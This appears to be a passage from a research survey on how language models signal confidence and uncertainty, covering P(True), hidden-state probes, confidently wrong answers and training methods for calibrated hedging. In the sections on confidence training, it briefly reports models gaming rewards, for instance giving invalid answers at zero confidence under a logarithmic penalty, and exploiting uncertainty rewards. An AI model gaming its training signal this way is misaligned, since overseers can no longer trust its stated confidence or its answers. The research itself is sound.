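Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model the question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. They used the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True), as the model's confidence. Unlike a stated percentage, P(True) comes directly from the token probabilities.

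Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved with examples, and improved again on short answers when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. This should help with near ties, because a prompt that lists Lyon three times and Marseille twice includes the close alternative that a prompt with only "Lyon" leaves out. The models were also worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own errors tend to be ones it rates as plausible.

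P(True) averaged 0.698 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, well below semantic entropy, but it seemed to improve with model size. It did better in the later word-naming experiments, where it was among the best of the model's own signals.

### Probes of hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal (hidden) state whether its answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token's state it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best token to read is "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC of several signals on TriviaQA.

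| Signal | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe at the answer outperformed the token scores by 0.10 in one model and 0.04 in the other. The advantage rarely carried over to other kinds of questions, so these probes did not pick up a general signal of truth.

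The probes were also weakest on the errors that matter most here. The researchers put each question to the model 30 times and grouped the questions by the answers it gave. The probes could identify questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. The AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.68 for questions on which a right and a wrong answer came up about equally often, and 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The hidden states therefore show fairly clearly when a model has no settled answer, but much less clearly when it alternates between a right and a wrong answer or keeps giving the same wrong one.

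Orgad and colleagues also let the probe choose among the 30 answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those the model usually got wrong in the same way but answered correctly at least once. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still keep giving the wrong one. But part of this gain is automatic. On those questions the most common answer is always wrong, so any method that sometimes picks another answer will gain something.

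*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that in ordinary question answering, a baseline using ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat the probes. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the hidden state contains anything the text lacks. Rough automatic marking can also create a false signal, and Orgad and colleagues marked most of their datasets that way.

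To remove such cues, the 2026 study used a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model reads a proposed final position that gives no hint of whether it is right. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. A hidden state can apparently contain more information than the output shows, but in this test it did so only when the model had partly worked out the answer.

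### The model's own knowledge or the question's difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues recognised early on that a confidence signal might only measure how hard a question is. They trained models to estimate, from the question alone, their chance of answering it correctly. The largest model's estimates had an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia. The researchers then took two models of equal size that had learned from different text, and selected the 1,476 questions that only one of them got right. Each model's estimates averaged 46% to 48% on the questions only it got right, and 41% on those only the other got right. The estimates did reflect each model's own knowledge, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

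Newer models show a similar pattern. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. On full test sets, probes using the other model's states usually did about as well. This is probably because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so evidence that one would fail helped predict that the other would too.

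The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models differed. Probes on a model's own states now did about 5% better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and question set, but had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in deeper layers, as one would expect if it came from recalling stored facts. However, all the probes did much worse on these questions than on the full sets.

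Popularity explains some of what is left over. In Cheang and colleagues' data from Llama-3-8B, 94% of the answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia were errors that depended little on the subject's name, compared with 34% for the most-viewed subjects. A detector that had learned only how well known a subject is would catch many of these errors, but it would miss errors driven by association, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago.

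### Errors made with high certainty

The strongest evidence against the idea that every confident error hides a doubt comes from errors on which the usual signals show confidence. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for such errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), using facts that a model had shown it could recall. They began with trivia questions that the model answered correctly in one greedy attempt and five sampled ones. They then put an introduction before the same questions, such as a child asking for help with a school project or a description of two students taking a test, and kept the questions that the model now got wrong. They counted an error as certain if the model's confidence in that answer was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

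Between 10% and 40% of the errors were certain, in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. This held whether the researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the next most probable token, or by semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several models, prompts and measures. The certain errors were also more consistent than random slips would be. For Llama-3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a certain error under either introduction did so under both, compared with about 4% expected by chance.

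Two details weaken the result. The introduction about Alice and Bob mentions that most students get at most three in four answers right and that Bob only needs to pass. A model that continues this text may give a wrong answer because Bob plausibly would. The child's request doesn't have this problem. The thresholds are also lower than the word "certain" suggests. For the base version of Mistral 7B, the first token needed a probability of only 0.5, so another token could have been almost as likely. But in the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth of the errors had a first token with a probability of at least 0.9, so no answer starting with a different token could have had a probability above 0.1.

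Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, counted an error as a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it was higher than its average confidence in right answers, whether or not the model knew the right answer. The table gives the share of wrong TriviaQA answers that met this definition.

| Signal | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
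| Probability of the answer | 26% | 32% | 21% | 23% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 20% | 53% | 32% | 42% |
| P(True) | 35% | 78% | 49% | 72% |
| All three combined | 17% | 44% | 23% | 34% |

Larger models made fewer errors, but a bigger share of those errors came with high confidence. But the definition of high confidence inflates some of these figures. If most right answers have a P(True) near 1, a few low scores pull the average down and many wrong answers can exceed it. When the researchers used each answer's rank instead of its raw score, the share of Llama-3.3 70B's errors that counted as high-confidence under P(True) fell from 78% to 31%.

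When asked to reconsider, the models also kept high-confidence errors more often than other errors. Training them to reply "I don't know" to questions they had got wrong worked less well on high-confidence errors too.

Xu and colleagues traced the cause in a separate experiment by training models on facts about invented creatures and objects. Adding false answers to the training data increased high-confidence errors, and the increase was faster when the false answers agreed with one another. Some high-confidence errors appeared even without false data. For each of these, the training data contained an average of 27 examples with a similar question whose answer matched the model's wrong one, which resembles knowledge overshadowing. Removing the most similar examples cut high-confidence errors from 0.7% of all answers to 0.1%.

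### Checking one model against others

A model that repeats the same wrong answer looks certain from its own replies, but other models may answer differently. Hamidieh and colleagues measure this as

disagreement = average similarity among the model's own answers − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

Suppose a model answers Lyon every time, so its semantic entropy is zero. One of four other models also answers Lyon, while the rest name other towns. If similarity is 1 for the same town and 0 otherwise, disagreement is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If all four answer Lyon, disagreement is zero.

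The researchers tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten kinds of task. Among the 5% of responses on which a model agreed with itself most, disagreement with the other models was significantly higher for wrong responses than for right ones. Adding this disagreement between models to the measure of self-agreement raised the AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the smaller models, two answers from each of five models worked better than ten from one, so the improvement did not depend on collecting more answers.

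The models may still have had doubts that their repeated answers didn't reveal. Disagreement between models also depends on the question's difficulty, since models tend to give different answers to questions that none of them can answer correctly. And it can't reveal a mistake that all the models make, which seems likely if they learned it from the same web pages. Voting experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that models share confident errors more often than ordinary ones. Keeping an answer from Llama-3.1 8B only if at least one of three other models supported it removed 65% of its ordinary errors but only 41% of its high-confidence ones. It also reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 69% to 59%.

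### Three kinds of confident error

These results make more sense if confident errors have at least three different causes.

In a close contest, the right answer or another candidate has nearly as much probability as the answer the model gives. This doubt can be measured, and only the wording of the answer hides it. The strict cases that Yeom and colleagues found are of this kind.

In other errors, the wrong answer dominates even though the model has encoded the right one. The child's-homework errors are the clearest example, since the same model had just answered the same questions correctly. The right answer may have almost no probability when the model replies, so sampling finds no competing answer. The context has to change before the model gives the right answer.

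In the remaining kind of error, the model has stored a wrong answer and nothing that competes with it. The models that Xu and colleagues trained on consistent falsehoods probably made errors of this kind. There is no reason to expect a hidden doubt here, any more than in a person who learned a wrong date from a textbook.

The table shows which signals should detect each kind of error. Parts of it are inferred, because none of these studies sorted its errors this way.

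| Signal | Close contest | Wrong answer dominates, right one encoded | False belief with no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities or semantic entropy | Yes | Only if the right answer keeps some probability | No |
| P(True) | Yes, especially if the prompt lists several samples | Sometimes | No |
| Probe of hidden states | Weakly | Sometimes | Only if the question looks hard |
| Disagreement between models | Often | If other models recall the fact | If other models did not learn the same falsehood |
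| First-token cue or thinking | Often | Often | No |
| Looking the fact up | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A first-token cue is useful only in research. Looking the fact up is the only check that doesn't depend on what a model has stored. When Xu and colleagues gave models 20 relevant passages for each trivia question, high-confidence errors fell by 65% to 72%.

### How to measure their shares

The published figures can't be added up into shares, because the studies used different questions and different thresholds for certainty. They also used models from 2025 or earlier. An experiment on current models could sort the errors in four steps:

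1. Collect unhedged wrong answers to several thousand factual questions, without telling the model how long or how certain to be. People should check the marking.
2. Put each question to the model another 100 times at temperature 1, including any thinking, and group the answers by meaning. If a rival appears at least 20 times, count the error as a close contest. Even a rival with 5% would be missing from all 100 answers less than 1% of the time.
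3. For the other errors, use the passage test from Calderon and colleagues to check whether the model has encoded the right answer. Do the same with facts from after the model's training ended, to find out how often the passage gives the answer away.
4. For whatever remains, replace the subject's name with an invented one. If the model still answers Lyon, then Lyon is its default guess for painters and not something it has stored about this one. If the answer depends on her name and survives rephrased and reversed questions, count it as a false belief.

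The last step may reveal a fourth kind of error, in which the model guesses but gives the same answer every time. No signal based on the model's replies would distinguish this from a false belief. With an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could tell the two apart more directly by searching the published training text for the false statement.

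## Methods that train or prompt a model to state its doubt

A signal of doubt helps users only if it reaches them. Developers can try to get it into the reply by training the model, changing the prompt or running extra checks before the user sees an answer. The results also help test the four explanations. For example, if right-or-wrong rewards keep doubt out of the reply, a different reward should bring it back.

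### Rewarding accurate confidence

With a right-or-wrong reward, "Lyon" earns the same whether the model states 45% or 100% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

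p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence q, and it is zero when q equals p. "Lyon" has a 45% chance of being right, so stating a confidence of 0.45 gives the highest expected reward, which is 0.45², or 0.2025.

| Reply | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.45 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
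| Lyon | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| Marseille | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model still gets a higher expected score by naming the likelier city, because that score is p², which rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct. Even a poor guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Under threshold scoring with a one-point deduction for wrong answers, the model would do better to decline when its chance of being right is 45%.

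With a logarithmic penalty, an honest "Lyon" has an expected reward of about −0.24, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state zero confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this in a simple game of predicting the next draw from five options, where the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. It was perfectly calibrated but never right. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On real questions, the model with the logarithmic penalty did not fall back on invalid answers.

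For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and how confident it was. The table compares the trained model with the base model and with a version rewarded only for correct answers. The TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions came without any text, so they test recall.

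| Test | Accuracy: right-or-wrong reward | Accuracy: Brier term added | ECE: base model | ECE: right-or-wrong reward | ECE: Brier term added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The small losses in accuracy are within the margin of error. On TriviaQA, the stated confidence also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with its AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.73.

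This is good evidence that a reward can train a model to state its doubt accurately, but weaker evidence that right-or-wrong rewards caused models to stop stating doubt. When asked to give its confidence as a number, the base model was already badly overconfident on TriviaQA, and right-or-wrong training left its calibration error almost unchanged. That fits better with the view that a model's stated confidence is unconnected to its doubt until training connects them.

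Transfer was uneven. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, the AUROC reached only 0.60, and the model still stated roughly 46% confidence on average even though it was right only 12% of the time. On CommonsenseQA, the model's confidence must have been mostly too low, because it was right 91% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.30.

One SimpleQA question is who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The model trained with the Brier term gave another wrong name with 25% confidence, and wrote in its analysis that the person was not well known in oceanography. In this case, the stated doubt seems to have come partly from an unfamiliar name and not from a comparison of candidates.

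The researchers also asked the same questions repeatedly and added up the confidence the model gave each different answer. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, as they should be when only one answer can be right. On other subjects they often exceeded 1. For example, a model might state 70% confidence in Lyon in one reply and 60% in Marseille in another.

The analysis makes replies longer. On HotpotQA, the model averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the version trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Leaving out the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error only from 0.03 to 0.09. Telling the right-or-wrong version to write the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward improved calibration much more than the instruction to reflect did.

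Training a model on one subject can cause errors in others. One version was briefly fine-tuned on written analyses and then trained on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning. It often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

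Later work examines why confidence training falls short. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from responses it produces. If it nearly always states 90% or 95% confidence, it hardly ever produces a reply stating 45% for training to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that the model's earlier habits therefore limit the result, and proposes first fine-tuning it on responses with a wide range of well-calibrated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that training confidence through generated words has drawbacks too, and proposes a numerical readout that training can adjust directly. Models can also exploit rewards for expressing uncertainty, so *UCPO* adjusts the size of the reward to the difficulty of the question and the model's progress.

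### Training towards the model's own spread of answers

A verdict of right or wrong on one attempt contains little information about how unsure the model was. If it answers "Lyon" and happens to be right, the Brier reward for that attempt is highest at 100% confidence. Only the average over many attempts favours 45%. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, therefore gave the model a target for each question, in four steps:

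1. Sample several answers to each training question at temperature 1, and turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Compare every pair of embeddings and calculate the entropy of the resulting table of similarities.
3. Convert the entropy into a probability of error by fitting an S-shaped curve to questions with known answers, a method called Platt scaling.
4. Train the model by reinforcement learning to state that probability.

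The entropy in the second step is

entropy = − sum of λ × ln λ

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table, scaled to add up to 1. If answers naming the same city counted as identical and all others as unrelated, each λ would be one city's share of the answers. Five answers of Lyon, four of Marseille and one of Dijon would then give 0.94 nats, the same as their semantic entropy. Real embeddings also register partial similarity.

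The reward is 1 minus the gap between the stated uncertainty and the target, and gaps below 0.05 count as 0.05. The model judges an answer it has already given, so this training does not change the answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real Google searches) and also tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Method | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
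|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Told to reason first | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Entropy target | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

The entropy target improved calibration much more than the Brier reward did, but it was no better at separating right from wrong answers. The excellent calibration on mathematics needs caution, because a model could also achieve it by stating nearly the same confidence for every answer. The study tested only one model.

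The method is limited for near misses because its target depends on the question rather than the answer. If the model answers Lyon in five of ten samples and Marseille in four, it learns to state the same uncertainty for either city. A user would learn that the answer is doubtful but not that Lyon is slightly more likely.

Still, the model's stated uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the target, without repeated sampling when it answered. A model can therefore learn to express something about the spread of its own answers that it doesn't normally mention. This is what one would expect if hedging words are simply unconnected to doubt. The model may also have learned which kinds of question are hard, which would produce a similar correlation.

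### Teaching faithful hedges

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to express uncertainty in words instead of numbers, without needing the correct answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult set of factual questions. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it, and chose a phrase to match that share, based on psychological research into how people understand expressions of uncertainty. They then fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers.

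With five answers of Lyon, four of Marseille and one of Dijon, the training examples for the painter would be:

| Answer | Agreement with the other nine | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 4 of 9 (44%) | possible |
| Marseille | 3 of 9 (33%) | somewhat doubtful |
| Dijon | 0 of 9 | impossible |

Unlike the entropy target, this gives each city its own level of doubt. The researchers used Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score, which is 0.5 for a model that never hedges. They tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Tülu 3 and two versions of OLMo 2. On PopQA, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt and 0.55 to 0.59 when told to express uncertainty. Training raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79.

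The improvement carried over to other question sets. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, up from 0.53 on both before training. Hedges that a model is instructed to use can be less consistent across tasks. Liu and Cohan found that phrases changed meaning from one task to another.

Training lowered the OLMo model's accuracy by up to 3.6 percentage points. Preparing the examples took 15 hours and fine-tuning about 2.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor. After that, a hedged reply takes hardly more computing time than an ordinary one.

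The experiment also tests whether word order prevents accurate hedging. In one version, another model worked the hedge into the sentence, typically before the name, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*". In the other, the answer came first and a sentence such as "It is very likely" followed. If word order were the obstacle, the later hedge should have done better, but it did worse in all three models, with scores of 0.59 to 0.73. The researchers suggest that hedges within the sentence are more natural and so easier to learn, which could hide a small advantage of the later position. Still, the result makes it unlikely that word order is the main obstacle.

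Faithful training is also the most direct support for the view that hedging words are unconnected to doubt. The researchers compared the OLMo model's answers before and after training and found that the words around the answers changed, but how often the model gave each answer changed little. However, the trained model sometimes hedged too much on questions it answered very consistently.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

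A faithful hedge reflects how consistently a model gives the same answer. If all ten answers say the painter came from Lyon, but she came from Marseille, the faithful reply is still "It is certain that she came from Lyon", and it gets a perfect score. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent a model from being confidently wrong. This is a serious gap because models make many of their errors consistently.

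Hedges can also be faithful but badly calibrated over many questions. If a model's answer makes up 45% of its samples on each of 100 questions, "possible" is the faithful hedge for all of them, whether 45 of the answers are right or only 10. If right-or-wrong rewards have moved nearly all the probability to Lyon, a faithful hedge will reflect that inflated probability.

The curve that Jenane and colleagues fitted can make the estimated probability of error correct on average. If answers are wrong 20% of the time when all the samples agree, the curve can assign them a 20% probability of error. But it assigns the same 20% to every such answer, so readers can't use it to identify the wrong ones. Identifying them takes information from outside the sampled answers, such as a document or a judgment of correctness from training.

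None of these studies sorted its questions by how familiar the name was, so they offer little direct evidence on the name-recognition view. Cheang and colleagues found that training a model to decline worked much less well on errors such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago. Training on hedges may have the same weakness, since a strong association can make the model repeat Chicago every time.

### How readers take a hedge

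Some faithful hedges would confuse people. After training with hedges inside the sentence, the OLMo model labelled 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". One sampled reply was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*". This hedge is faithful because few other samples agreed with the answer, but someone who had asked for the director would read it as a denial and might wonder why the model mentioned Michell at all. "I'm not sure, but my best guess is Roger Michell" would express the same doubt without ruling out the answer.

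Ratings collected by Tao and colleagues suggest that people also differ a lot in how they interpret more ordinary hedges. Five people rated the confidence of each of 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of careful raters' average for that level of confidence. Of the 50,000 ratings, 12,762 remained, and only 1,622 sentences had three or more. If everyone had rated as the careful group did, we would expect about two thirds of the ratings to remain. Carelessness explains part of the loss, since some people gave 100 to refusals to answer.

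Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy. The benefit presumably depends on how informative the hedges are. If a model hedges every answer about an obscure painter, readers can't use the hedge to decide which answers to check.

### Naming more than one candidate

The most useful reply about the painter would mention both cities. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tested a prompt that asks for a probability distribution over several candidate answers, so the model has to weigh them against each other. Compared with asking for a single confidence figure, this improved calibration and better separated right answers from wrong ones without reducing accuracy, with larger gains for smaller models.

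However, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that the method worsened both the Brier score and the calibration error of Qwen3-4B on olympiad mathematics. It also cites research in which models listed several candidates with a confidence for each, and the figures often added up to more than 1. Requiring a total of exactly 1 removes that contradiction, but a model that has never stored the right town must then divide all its confidence among wrong ones unless "some other town" is an option.

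Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers in the list, minus the average Brier penalty. Mentioning Marseille therefore adds 0.40 to the expected number of right answers, whereas a right-or-wrong reward for a single answer gives the model no reason to mention it.

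The researchers compared this with a model they had trained to give one answer and its confidence in that answer, which they asked three times. One test used HotpotQA questions that each had one right answer and were missing paragraphs. The other used medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses.

| Test | Method | Different right answers found, on average | First or single answer right | Tokens for all three |
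|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | One answer, asked three times | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers in one reply | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| Medical cases | One answer, asked three times | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| Medical cases | Three answers in one reply | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |

A single reply with three answers contained more right answers and used about a third of the tokens. On the medical cases, however, the first answer was right much less often. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that training on single answers still makes the top answer more accurate.

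Calibration was worse on HotpotQA, where the calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model that gave one answer at a time. The trained model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Training should have corrected this but did not, which looks like the problem of earlier habits that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes. For the painter, a sound list might give 45% to Lyon, 40% to Marseille and 2% to a third town, leaving 13% for towns it doesn't name. On easy questions, a fixed list of three also gives the reader two wrong answers along with the one the model was sure of.

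### Can a model describe its own candidates?

A model might instead write a sentence such as "probably Lyon, but it could also be Marseille". Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can summarise the answers they would give if asked the same question repeatedly. To score a summary, they took a fresh answer from the model, hid one word and had a second model predict it twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. The score measures how far apart the two predictions are, so lower is better.

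| Model | Ordinary answer | Asked to cover all possibilities | Told to reason about them first | Given 20 sampled answers to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking these models to cover all possibilities produced worse results than an ordinary answer, and reasoning made the results worse still. Four models trained by reinforcement learning to reason did no better. But the models summarised well when they were given a list of their own sampled answers. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries were about as good as those people wrote.

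When Kirchhof and colleagues examined Qwen2.5 72B more closely, they found that its reasoned summaries listed answers that seemed plausible, not the ones it would actually give. For 46% of questions, the model's repeated answers differed, and an ordinary reply did not show this. For the other 54%, the repeated answers all agreed, yet about two thirds of the summaries still presented several possibilities. A user who asked "could it be anywhere else?" might therefore be given a doubt that the model's own answers don't support.

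This supports part of the first-word view, that a single reply leaves out candidate answers that would appear in repeated replies. It also shows that the model can't easily recover those candidates by reflecting on the question.

Listing more possibilities still has some value. On Natural Questions, a language model acting as judge found the true answer in 71.3% of ordinary replies, 74.1% of reasoned summaries and 76.0% of summaries of sampled answers. Some of that gain comes from length, since a longer reply has more chances to include the right answer.

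A less specific answer can cover two candidates without listing them. In the painter example, "a city in south-eastern France" would be true at least 85% of the time, because Lyon and Marseille are both there. Right-or-wrong rewards discourage less specific answers. These answers also work only when the candidates share something informative. George Washington and George Washington Carver were both American, but "an American" would rarely answer the question.

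### Checks when the model answers

Repeated sampling needs no training and can reveal when competing answers are almost equally likely, whatever the subject. Its main drawback is the extra computation, since the model has to generate every sample. The delay was modest in tests by Kirchhof and colleagues. An ordinary answer took 1.6 seconds on average, while sampling and summarising took 3.7 seconds with ten samples and 4.5 seconds with twenty.

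Sampling is not always better than asking a model to state its doubt. The table shows how three methods performed with GPT-5 mini on two question sets in the study by Tao and colleagues.

| Method | ECE, NQ-Open | AUROC, NQ-Open | ECE, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to hedge when unsure | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Stated percentage | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

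Sampling gave by far the best calibration, but stated percentages separated right answers from wrong ones about as well and needed only one reply. A developer who just wants to flag the most doubtful answers might not find the extra samples worth generating.

Thinking before answering can help a model recall a fact, but it makes the probability of the answer's tokens a less useful signal of doubt. Damani and colleagues measured the average of this probability after a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had reasoned. The average predicted which answers were right no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on SimpleQA. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so the final answer repeats a choice already in the text. If the reasoning contains "so she was from Lyon", the model will give "Lyon" a probability near 1 in the final answer,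 even if Marseille was a close second earlier. Checking the probability of the final answer's first word would then miss the earlier doubt, but sampling the whole reply again, including the reasoning, could still reveal it.

Looking the fact up can correct even a fact the model has learned wrong, but it adds a search and more text for the model to process, and it works only if the search finds the right text. On the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, which resemble a failed search, the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards answered 46% correctly and stated close to 100% confidence throughout. With the Brier term, accuracy was 44%, but the calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.08 and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.80.

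One of these questions asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, whom the reference answer describes as "Lithuanian-born French". The paragraphs mentioned several of his French and Italian films but not where he was from. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards answered "American". The model trained with the Brier term considered both French and Italian, then chose French with 40% confidence.
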